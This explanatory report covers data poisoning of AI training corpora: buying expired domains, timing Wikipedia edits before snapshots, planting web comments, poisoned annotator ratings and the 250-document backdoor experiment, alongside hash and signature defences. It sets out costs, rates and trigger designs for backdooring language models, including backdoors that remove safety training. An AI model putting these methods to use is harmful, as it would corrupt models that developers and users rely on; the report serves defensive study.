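# Data poisoning in AI training corpora, and how Merkle trees, audits and lineage records detect tampering

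## Training data, poisoning and what an integrity check can show

An AI model gets most of its behaviour from examples. Developers gather a large body of text, images or other records, called a training corpus, and run an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs fit those records. Data poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or removing training data so that the resulting model misbehaves.

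Training corpora are now too large for people to read through, so protecting them depends on automated checks. LAION-5B, a public collection for training image models, lists five billion image addresses with captions, and *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gives the total size of those images as several hundred terabytes. What a check can catch depends on when it happens and on who could alter the data before and after it.

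### From web page to model

Take a corpus of the LAION kind, pairs of pictures and captions, and follow it from the web to a finished model.

To collect images for a training corpus, a program crawls web pages and records each image's address and the text beside it. The maintainer, the group that publishes the corpus, often distributes only this index because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Everyone who trains on the corpus then downloads the images from the original websites, so each website's owner can alter part of the corpus, even years after the maintainer has finished work. Other corpora contain a stored copy, or snapshot, of pages such as Wikipedia's. Anyone who can edit those pages can alter the corpus until the snapshot is taken.

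Next, the maintainer uses software to remove duplicates, broken files and unwanted material. Whoever sets the filtering rules can also poison the data, less noticeably, by removing examples the model needs. For instance, a model trained without images of stop signs in snow will probably do badly at recognizing them.

Labels are the answers attached to the examples. In LAION-style corpora, the label is the caption taken from the web page, so the page's author wrote it. The index stores that caption, so a later owner of the site can swap the picture but can't change the caption. In other datasets, people label the examples. Chatbots are trained further on sample answers and on human ratings of answers, and each participant can write a little of this data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that developers may draw this material from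 large numbers of participants.

The finished records are stored on servers and sent over networks. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) identifies insiders and interception in transit as the routes for tampering at this stage. The paper describes training data as widely copied and weakly authenticated, with "rarely more than an MD5 hash on a website" to check a copy against.

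Before and during training, software shuffles the records and feeds them to the model in small groups, in a new random order on each pass. Shuffling doesn't change the content of the records, but the order comes from a random number generator, which NIST counts among the code an attacker might alter. Shuffling also complicates checking, because a single hash of a whole file depends on the order of its contents. A trainer has to check the file before the shuffle or check it in pieces.

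Finally, whoever runs the training has almost complete control over the resulting model. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who sends a dataset to a cloud provider and gets back a trained model. A dishonest provider can add examples, change the training settings, or set the model's parameters by hand. The customer's own copy of the data doesn't change, so checking it can't reveal the tampering.

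### What an attacker wants

The simplest aim of poisoning is to make a model worse at everything until people stop using it, which NIST calls availability poisoning. In 2008, researchers did this to a spam filter by training it on spam full of words from ordinary mail, which made it block more legitimate messages. Developers usually notice this kind of damage in their routine accuracy figures.

In a targeted error, the attacker wants the model to give wrong answers on a few particular inputs, such as one person's photograph, and right answers everywhere else. An attacker who controls the labels can cause this with label flips, which change an example's recorded class but not the example itself. The model learns the wrong class for that photograph, and its average accuracy hardly changes.

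A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain signal, called the trigger. The attacker has to get the trigger into the training data and, later, into the input the model receives in use. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists faint visual patterns, single words, whole sentences and styles of writing as triggers.

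Gu and colleagues used a dataset of 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). They added copies of stop signs to the training set with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note near the bottom, and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The resulting model scored 89.3% on ordinary signs, against 90.0% for a model trained on clean data, but it classified stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time. They then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

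That 90.3% is the attack success rate, the share of relevant test inputs (here, stop signs with the square) on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. It must be reported with the accuracy on clean inputs, because the attack depends on both. A customer who tests the model on ordinary photographs sees accuracy drop by less than one point and accepts the model.

The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the training data. If 100 pictures in a corpus of 10,000 carry the square and the false label, the rate is 1% of records. With text, a percentage can mislead if its unit isn't stated, because documents vary in length. Suppose 100 documents in a corpus of a million are poisoned, and each is ten times as long as a clean one. They make up 0.01% of the records but about 0.1% of the tokens, the word fragments in which language models read text.

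Research on data poisoning predates today's AI models. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attacked a type of classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. They trained it on 100 images of handwritten digits. In their sample runs, adding one image computed to do as much harm as possible raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. They assumed the attacker knew the whole training set, which they conceded was generally unrealistic. *BadNets* brought backdoors to neural networks in 2017. Most of this work assumed that the attacker could tamper with the data. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could do so to the web-scale corpora then in use, through expired domains and edited snapshots. They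 knew of no real attack on such a corpus at the time.

### What a hash is

A hash function maps data of any length to a short value of fixed length, as described in NIST's *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms*. The usual choice, SHA-256, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the input is one caption or a terabyte of photographs. The same input always gives the same value, and changing one pixel gives a value that looks unrelated. A trainer who has the hash that the maintainer computed last year can hash today's copy and compare the two values.

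There are far more possible files than there are 256-bit values, so different files with the same hash must exist. The protection rests on nobody being able to find them. NIST's *Hash Functions* separates two versions of that task. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same hash. Second-preimage resistance means that, given one particular input, nobody can feasibly find another that matches its hash. (A further property, preimage resistance, makes it infeasible to work back from a randomly chosen hash to an input that produces it.)

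An outsider who wants to replace a picture already in the corpus must find a different file that matches the hash the maintainer published for it, which is the second-preimage task. A dishonest maintainer can choose both files, so they only face the collision task. If collisions could be found, the maintainer could prepare a harmless version and a poisoned version with the same hash, show the harmless one to an auditor and send the poisoned one to the trainer.

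The maintainer's task is easier, but still infeasible with a sound hash function. Among *n* files there are roughly *n*²/2 pairs, so a match among 2²⁵⁶ possible values becomes likely at around 2¹²⁸ files, which is more than any computer can hash. NIST therefore rates SHA-256 at 128 bits of strength against collisions. Against second preimages, the rating is 256 − L bits, where L is the base-2 logarithm of the input's length in 512-bit blocks. For a one-terabyte file, L is about 34, which leaves about 222 bits.

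Cryptographers have found collisions only for weakened versions of SHA-256. *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* describes one, found in 1.2 hours, for a version cut from 64 steps to 31, and later work has reached 35 steps. For MD5, the older function whose values Stokes and colleagues saw beside datasets, anyone with a laptop can now make collisions. An MD5 value will still expose a damaged download, but it doesn't protect against a supplier who prepares two versions with the same MD5 value.

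### Unchanged, authentic, harmless

A person about to train a model on a corpus wants to know whether the data is unchanged, whether it came from the stated source, and whether it is harmless. These are separate questions, but people often take a yes to one as a yes to the others.

Dang's *Secure Hash Standard*, the US government document that specifies SHA-256, describes hashes as a way to detect whether messages have changed since the hashes were generated. A hash therefore cannot reveal poisoning that happened before it was generated. The reference hash also has to come from somewhere the attacker cannot write, because someone who can replace both the file and its reference hash will pass the check every time.

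Proving a dataset's origin requires a digital signature, a value that only the holder of a secret key can make and anyone can verify with the matching public key. In the system that Stokes and colleagues propose, the dataset's creator hashes the data and labels together, puts the hashes in a manifest and signs it. A trainer verifies the signature and then recomputes the hashes. The hashes need to cover the labels because a hash of the images alone would not detect a flipped label. A valid signature only shows which key signed the manifest, so an honest and careful organisation can still unknowingly sign a dataset gathered from a poisoned page.

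Neither tool can show that data is harmless. Stokes and colleagues present theirs as a way to prevent poisoning and prefer it to statistical detectors, which miss some poison and flag some clean data. That preference is reasonable for tampering that happens after the creator signs, but the signed manifest does nothing about poison already in the data by then. A detector is more useful there, even with a high error rate. Carlini and colleagues are more explicit about this limit, stating that their own hash-based defence assumes an honest maintainer and an index that is not already poisoned.

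It is also a mistake to read every hash mismatch as an attack. Carlini and colleagues had the original 2018 files of Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million captioned web images, and downloaded the same addresses again in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their old hashes. Websites routinely re-encode, crop and resize images, which changes their hashes. The researchers also searched the dataset for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one, and its new owner was showing advertisements. A strict hash check would have discarded some 60% of the surviving images to guard against an attack they did not find in this dataset. A cautious developer may still be right to accept such a large loss of data.

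### Poison before the hash and after it

Two invented timelines, modelled on the two attacks that Carlini and colleagues studied, show the limit of hashing most clearly. In both, the trainer does everything correctly.

| Day | Poison arrives after the hash | Poison arrives before the hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A maintainer downloads a clean picture from a website. | An attacker inserts a false passage into an encyclopedia article. |
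| 2 | The maintainer publishes the picture's hash. | A curator copies the encyclopedia, false passage included, and publishes the copy's hash. |
| 3 | An attacker takes over the website and replaces the picture. | A volunteer editor notices the passage and deletes it from the live article. |
| 30 | A trainer downloads the picture, finds that the hashes differ, and discards it. | A trainer downloads the copy, finds that the hashes agree, and trains on the false passage. |

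In the left-hand column, the check detects any replacement picture, however subtle. NIST recommends it for this situation as a "basic integrity check" on web downloads. In the right-hand column, the published hash matches the poisoned text. The volunteer's correction cannot reach the trainer, and a copy with the false passage removed would fail verification because its hash would be different.

Better hashing cannot solve the problems in the right-hand column, but inspecting the data before hashing it can help. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a curator hold a snapshot back for a while and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime before releasing it. A hash taken after those corrections protects a cleaner copy, including whatever the moderators missed.

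The same timing problem arises at every stage of the pipeline. A maintainer may hash the raw pictures and then run a program that shrinks them all to a standard size. The resized files have new hashes, so the old ones can't be used to check them. If somebody alters a few pictures during the resizing, the maintainer's next round of hashes will be computed from the altered files, and later checks against those hashes won't reveal the change.

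## How poisoned material gets into a corpus

How poisoned material enters a dataset determines who can attack it and which checks could stop them. Some attackers have years to act, but a vandal on Wikipedia may have only minutes before another editor reverts the change.

### Buying expired domains

Carlini and colleagues call their first attack split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the trainer see different content at the same address. It works on datasets published as lists of web addresses. When an owner stops paying to renew an internet domain, anyone can buy it and send whatever they like to people who request the old images. The buyer doesn't need to know when someone will download the dataset, as long as they keep the domain until then.

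In May and August 2022, the researchers used two data centres to look up every domain in ten image datasets. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also listed it for sale. Expired domains hosted a larger share of the images in older datasets. The share was 6.5% in PubFig, a 2010 collection of faces, and 0.7% in LAION-400M, a 2021 collection of 408 million captioned images. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and some of its domains had already expired by the day of its release, when $1,000 would have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images.

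An attacker who started with the domains that offered the most images per dollar could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

The researchers tested whether an attacker could succeed without changing the captions. They chose 1,000 images whose captions already suited the attack, replaced those images in their own copy of LAION-400M, and trained a model on the result. The model gave the targeted picture the intended wrong label in 60% of trials.

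To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, logged every request and answered it with a "not found" error. About 15 million requests arrived each month, many of them unrelated to the datasets. The researchers therefore counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in a dataset, and those images made up at least half of that address's requests. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months, and a real attacker could have poisoned all of them. The true number was probably higher, because the test missed anyone who split a download across several internet addresses.

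The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the attack. Their search of Conceptual Captions turned up only an advertiser. They also compared LAION-400M at its release with two later downloads and found that 183 million images across 4.2 million domains had changed by August 2022. They inspected a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and none looked malicious, though a sample of that size could easily have missed a small attack. Florian Tramèr, one of the researchers, told IEEE Spectrum that attackers may not have had enough incentive yet, but that advertisers could have a strong one.

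The prices and download counts are from 2022 and 2023, and some of the datasets have since become safer. After hearing from the researchers, the maintainers of Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B published SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

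The check is optional, though, and earlier experience suggests many people won't use it. Two face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already came with hashes, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. Three large datasets released in 2023, after the attack was public, had no hashes.

### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Wikipedia doesn't allow developers to crawl its live site for training data, so they use its regular snapshots. In 2022, it began a snapshot of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, copying articles in a predictable order over nearly a day. Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could estimate when Wikipedia would copy a given article. In the attack they call frontrunning, someone inserts false text shortly before then, so the text only has to survive until Wikipedia copies the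 article.

To estimate how often this would work, the researchers measured how quickly editors reversed bad edits over 18 months of Wikipedia's history. About half of the reversals came within five minutes, but roughly a third took more than an hour. Allowing for errors in predicting when each article would be copied, they estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of articles.

That figure is best read as the average chance that a single edit succeeds. Nobody could attack every article, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks suspicious accounts, but an attacker who cared about only one article could try repeatedly. The researchers made no edits, so they did not test the estimate directly.

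Of the 35 non-English Wikipedia editions studied, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. Estimates of the share of articles that could be poisoned ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Small editions take less time to copy, which makes it easier to predict when a given article will be copied. Non-English training sets also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

One of the two countermeasures Carlini and colleagues proposed is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to reverse vandalism. If Wikipedia spread its copying randomly over 24 hours, a false edit that lasted 2.5 hours would have about a one-in-ten chance of being live when the article was copied. The researchers therefore estimate that this would protect 89.5% of articles, provided the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit from new accounts.

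It is hard to tell how much this would improve on the existing system, because the estimates for the two rest on different assumptions. The 10.5% of articles left unprotected is more than the 6.5% estimated for the existing system, but the 6.5% is deliberately low, while the 10.5% comes from an average reversal time.

The other countermeasure is to delay the release of each snapshot and apply the corrections that editors make in the meantime. Editors reverse 50% of vandalism within five minutes and about 90% within a day, so a one-day wait would reduce the share that remains from 50% to 10%. Only corrections from trusted editors should be applied, because an attacker could otherwise use the wait to delete accurate passages.

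This looks like the stronger of the two measures, since it doesn't depend on keeping the copying time secret. But it relies on someone noticing the false text, so it would be less effective for articles that few people watch, languages with few editors, and changes subtle enough to look correct to a reader.

In January 2026, Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, stopped producing its mid-month snapshot and began publishing a new set of files alongside the old ones (Wikimedia, 2026). It recommended the new files because they were more stable. Its description of the change doesn't include a random order or a waiting period. Monthly snapshots give attackers fewer opportunities, but false text that gets in stays in the latest snapshot for longer.

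According to Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, software builds the new files from a stored table of page histories, so the timing measurements from 2022 may not apply to them. However, Wikimedia kept the older process that exports the current text of articles and had no plans to remove it, so anyone who trains on that export may still face the original problem.

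### Posting comments on other people's websites

Split-view poisoning and frontrunning both target pages that the attacker knows will be in the dataset. Most text for language models comes from much broader collections, especially Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that grows every month. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied an attacker who owns no websites and uses software to post comments under other people's articles. A comment has to stay up until a crawler visits, and then remain in the text after programs convert the raw web pages into training data.

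Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of success with their HALFLIFE method, which multiplies the shares of pages or comments that pass each stage. They took saved pages from a late-2025 crawl, replaced real comments with test comments averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the filters developed for Dolma 3, a public training corpus.

| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
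| The comment is still there after software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page scores high enough for quality | 47.1% |

The last three stages together let through 5.5% of pages, so the overall estimate is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. (Graf and colleagues give 0.15% in their introduction.) Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in a language model. At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the corpus.

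Most of those attempts would fail immediately because the pages have no comment section. An attacker who skipped such pages would need to place only about 6,300 comments, since roughly 4% of placed comments reach the corpus. That is a small number for automated software, so the attack looks easier than it does from the headline figure.

However, placing the comments could be much harder than the estimate assumes. Graf and colleagues counted every page with comments as open to attack, but in a separate count of 372,883 such pages, only 84,429 accepted comments from people without an account. If the attacker could use only those, the overall rate would fall to about 0.03%, and they would have to try some 820,000 randomly chosen pages. To avoid harming live websites, the researchers tested posting only on their own installation of WordPress, the most common comment platform, with its default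 settings. Their estimate therefore doesn't account for spam filters and human moderators, which could remove a comment before a crawler collected it.

The calculation for 250 documents is a better guide to the danger than the 0.13% figure, because it describes an attack that someone might attempt. Comments would reach 0.13% of the corpus's documents only if an attacker tried every page in the crawl. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067%.

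The researchers used the same method to rule out advertisements as a route into the corpus, although advertisers also place text on other people's pages. Among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, 93% were empty placeholders that a browser would fill in later, and the researchers found no text advertisements. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most advertisements appeared, but usually inside a separate frame whose text the crawler couldn't read. None of the text it could read came from an advertiser.

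Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on several kinds of poison. The rewriting preserved only 6.7% of the triggers in one type of backdoor, but it preserved the claim in 65% of comments saying that one company was better than another. Rewriting may therefore offer some protection against backdoors but much less against propaganda.

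Developers could also strip out comments before extracting a page's text, or give less weight to pages that let anyone post. Either step would reduce the amount of useful discussion in the corpus. The filters currently judge a page as a whole, so a planted comment can pass because the article above it is good.

### Insiders, annotators and hosts

Attackers who already have access to the data don't need these methods, and the countermeasures Carlini and colleagues propose aren't designed to stop these attackers.

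An employee who can write to the stored corpus may need that access only once. If they alter the corpus after filtering and before training, their text bypasses the filters that remove most planted comments.

Annotators, who label examples or rate a chatbot's answers, control only the items they are given, and only while the job lasts. But unlike the buyer of an expired domain, they can choose the label. A company that supplies annotators could coordinate false labels across many workers. Researchers have shown in experiments that poisoned ratings can plant a backdoor that removes a chatbot's safety training. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 2,000 of these poisoned examples and their clean originals through three standard sets of text filters. The shares that survived differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases more of the poisoned versions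 survived, so filters made for web pages are little help against a dishonest annotator.

Whoever controls the server that hosts a dataset can alter every copy downloaded until somebody notices. They can also send an altered copy to one customer and the correct one to everyone else, which is harder to discover. A compromised download program would give an attacker similar power. Because the download program img2dataset is popular, Carlini and colleagues could easily offer a hash check to most users at once, but one malicious update could also affect most of them.

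### False answers from live search

Many chatbots search the web while they answer a question and use what they find, so a false web page can change their answers without any training on it. News reports about poisoned AI often describe this rather than poisoned training data.

In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Schneier quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with the journalist in first place. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. Despite the post's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching, since that is far too soon for it to have been crawled, filtered and used to train a new model.

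*DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) describes a deliberate campaign with a similar result. Members of a Reddit forum devoted to misleading AI models had spread a false story that US Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI-generated answers included the claims that Vance had died of rabies and had given it to President Trump, who had also died.

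A search company can fix this kind of error by blocking the page, but that has no effect on a model that has already learned from the text. To show that a campaign has poisoned training data, researchers need evidence that its material entered a corpus, that a developer trained on it, and that the model behaves differently as a result. So far, most of the evidence on real campaigns concerns the first.

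### Propaganda in web archives

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has published millions of pieces of Russian propaganda. DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl for this material in its audit *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). The archive held 37 articles from the network in November 2024 and about 40,000 English-language pages a year later. The network's site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes the pages easy to collect.

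Common Crawl collects roughly two billion pages a month, so 40,000 pages would be only 0.002% of one month's crawl. The pages' influence could be larger on subjects that few other sources cover, or in languages with less text online. DFRLab concludes that the pages will almost certainly skew the answers of future models on topics that matter to Russian foreign policy.

The audit doesn't show that this has happened. DFRLab looked for effects on Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large, downloadable model from Meta. The researchers entered the opening of an article and checked whether the model continued it word for word, which would suggest that the article was in its training data. But that data ended in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so the test couldn't reveal anything about the network.

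The model reproduced almost exactly an article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, that repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023. The model's output is good evidence that the article was in the training data. It doesn't establish that the model treats the story as true, or would repeat it to someone who asked about the laboratories, because a model can learn to reproduce a text without adopting its claims.

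Results for other campaigns were mixed. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the model reproduced none of the text DFRLab tested. DFRLab takes this as a sign that Meta's filters can keep archived pages out of training. That may be right, but the pages could still have been in the training data, because models often fail to memorise text that appears there only once or twice.

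Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media, failed because its websites load their articles with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl doesn't run JavaScript, so it saved the pages without the article text. Some press releases on the same sites didn't need JavaScript, and the model could reproduce one of them almost word for word.

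### Nightshade and Poison Fountain

Some artists and programmers openly poison data to protest against companies that train on their work without permission. Zhang and colleagues searched 931,640 Reddit posts about AI and found 3,312 that discussed or reported some action against it. Data poisoning accounted for 151 of these, far fewer than image cloaking, in which artists make faint changes to their pictures to interfere with training.

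Nightshade, released in January 2024, belongs to both categories. It alters a picture so that a model trained on it learns to connect a word with the wrong kind of image. Zhang and colleagues report that people downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in five days. They also cite an experiment by Nightshade's developers in which fewer than 100 altered images corrupted how the image generator Stable Diffusion XL responded to a particular prompt.

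These numbers don't show that the campaign succeeded. People who download the program may never use it, and the pictures they alter may never enter a corpus. The experiment shows that a model can be vulnerable if it trains on the pictures. Later research found that this kind of protection weakens when developers adapt their training or apply simple processing such as enlarging the images. Since developers routinely resize pictures, Nightshade may be less effective in practice than in the laboratory.

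Poison Fountain targets language models. Futurism reported its launch in January 2026 and cited an anonymous source who said its members work for major American AI companies. The method does not require working at one. Owners of participating websites set their servers to recognise AI crawlers and send them text and code from the project's own service, which they can do for as long as they run the site. The developer can also improve the poison for every participant at once, and announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026.

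Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026 and checked 322 usable ones by hand. They found errors in 68%, such as invented facts, misused commands and faulty logic. They found no errors in the rest, so even a dedicated poisoning service produces a good deal of harmless material.

They then ran the responses through filters that developers have used to build public training sets. The filters for code accepted 93.6% of Poison Fountain's programs, compared with 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For text, one set of filters accepted 50.8%, another 13.0% and a third 0.1%. Most rejections came from a formatting rule that removed genuine technical documentation even more often, so even the strict filters weren't detecting the errors.

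Very little of this material is known to have reached an archive. Zhang and colleagues found 14 Poison Fountain documents in Common Crawl's collections from January to June 2026, all from the developer's own address. The one independent website they identified as using the service didn't appear in the archive. The code filters they tested are for files from GitHub, not web pages, so the 93.6% figure applies only if someone uploads the code to GitHub.

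The 250 poisoned documents that planted a backdoor all taught the model the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain's documents contain many unrelated errors, which don't reinforce one another in the same way, so those 14 documents shouldn't be compared with the 250. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on the service's output, so its effect is unknown.

They traced the output of another program, Nepenthes, further. Nepenthes traps crawlers in an endless series of meaningless pages to waste their time. Common Crawl saved 53 of these pages in 2025, during the period covered by FineWeb, a public training corpus. The researchers searched the parts of FineWeb that could contain 36 of the pages and found one, with a time stamp that matched Common Crawl's record to the second. This confirms that deliberately generated nonsense can get from a website into a released corpus, although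 filtering removed nearly all of it.

Poison Fountain's output would be harder to find in a corpus. The service writes a new document for almost every request, so hashes of known poisoned documents wouldn't match new ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers watch the forums where people disclose the addresses of such services, and treat those addresses as a warning. A developer who has recorded where each document came from can then remove everything from a listed address. But a participating website delivers the poison under its own address, and its owner may never say publicly that the site takes part.

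## How much poison it takes and whether the effect lasts

For a poisoning attack to work, a planted document has to enter the corpus, and the model has to learn the planted behaviour and keep it through the rest of its training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and, increasingly, operate software. Poison from the open web mostly enters during pretraining, so its effect has to last through post-training.

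### Percentages and counts

Researchers who studied pretraining used to assume that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the corpus. A 2024 experiment by Yiming Zhang and others used 0.1%. Under that assumption, forecasts for larger models involve more poisoned text, because developers train larger models on more text. A common rule of thumb, Chinchilla scaling, is 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a model with 600 million parameters needs 12 billion tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion.

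If an attacker has to supply 0.1% of the training tokens and each poisoned document is 1,680 tokens long, the attack takes about 7,000 documents for the smaller model and about 155,000 for the larger one. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because the number of documents needed grows with the corpus.

If a model only has to see a certain number of poisoned documents, the forecast is the opposite. The attacker's work stays the same, while a bigger corpus takes in more of the web and offers more places to plant something. (Planting is still a gamble, since most planted comments never reach a corpus.)

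### The 250-document experiment

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch to find out which forecast was right. They used four sizes (600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters), each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text, making eight combinations of size and data. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, and they trained three models with different random seeds at each of these amounts.

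Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally without it. To test this, the researchers had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the outputs, a measure of how hard text is to predict. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

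The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The models also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training data and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. The attack worked just as well on the larger model, even though the poisoned share of its training data was about 22 times smaller.

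One possible reason dilution matters so little is that two effects cancel out. Larger models train on more clean text, which could dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example. The extra runs suggest instead that dilution itself was weak, because the attack worked about equally well when the amount of clean text changed while the model's size stayed the same. But these runs covered only a fourfold range of data, so a small effect could be hard to see.

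The result is good evidence that the number of poisoned documents needed to produce this one behaviour stays nearly constant in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The largest current models are far bigger, and nobody has published the same experiment on one of them.

### What changes the number

Souly and colleagues also taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Runs with very different shares had similar attack success rates after training on the same number of poisoned examples.

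A model updates its parameters after each small batch of examples. When more of each batch was poisoned, the model needed more poisoned examples in total. The researchers suspect that it has to make a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. An attacker whose documents are scattered through a huge corpus would get those separate updates without having to arrange them.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned ones needed. They fitted this curve to the results, where *n* is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples:

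attack success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^β)

For any fixed success rate, 0.86^β × ln *n* has to stay the same. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies ln *n* by 5/3, so β has to rise by ln(5/3) / ln(1/0.86), or about 3.4. The attacker therefore needs three or four extra examples when there is a hundred times more data. The researchers warn that slightly different data could have produced a different equation, so the equation is best read as a rough description of the range they tested.

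They then used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. Pushing the success rate above 80% took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

But the number of poisoned examples needed did depend on the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. With 1,000 examples, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers cut the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which tested models that match pictures with captions, also found that success depended on the number of poisoned samples, but a noisier dataset required more of them. So there is no reason to treat 250 as a fixed threshold for language models in general.

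### Damage to general quality

The percentage of poisoned data may still be the right measure when an attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters with different shares of poisoned tokens. They measured how much each model's perplexity on clean text rose relative to a matching model trained without poison. This relative increase roughly followed a power law, *C* × ε^*a*, where ε is the poisoned share of tokens and *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained.

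The simplest theory predicts that *a* is 2. A fully trained model is at a minimum of its loss, where any small change to its parameters makes its predictions worse. A little poison shifts the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and near the minimum the loss increases with the square of that distance. Halving the poison should therefore cut the damage to a quarter.

The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues prove is generally impossible under those smooth conditions. They explain the difference with a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. There, the exponent depends on how much data the model has relative to its size. In one case they work out, *a* is 0.5 when data is scarce, so removing 99% of the poison would remove 90% of the damage. When data is plentiful, *a* rises to 1, and removing the same share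 would remove 99% of the damage. Applying this to real language models takes further assumptions, which they say remain open.

This theory neither supports nor contradicts the near-constant number, because it doesn't measure whether a backdoor works. A model can write ordinary text almost as well as before and still produce gibberish after a trigger. A developer's routine measurements of overall quality are therefore unlikely to reveal 250 poisoned documents.

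### Whether later training removes the poison

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, but they did run some smaller tests. When they continued pretraining Pythia on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. When they put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero.

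The researchers also simulated safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples brought the attack's success rate below 30% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 brought it close to zero on Pythia. This test was easier than the usual problem because the researchers knew the planted behaviour involved German and could train against it, while a developer usually doesn't know what an attacker has planted.

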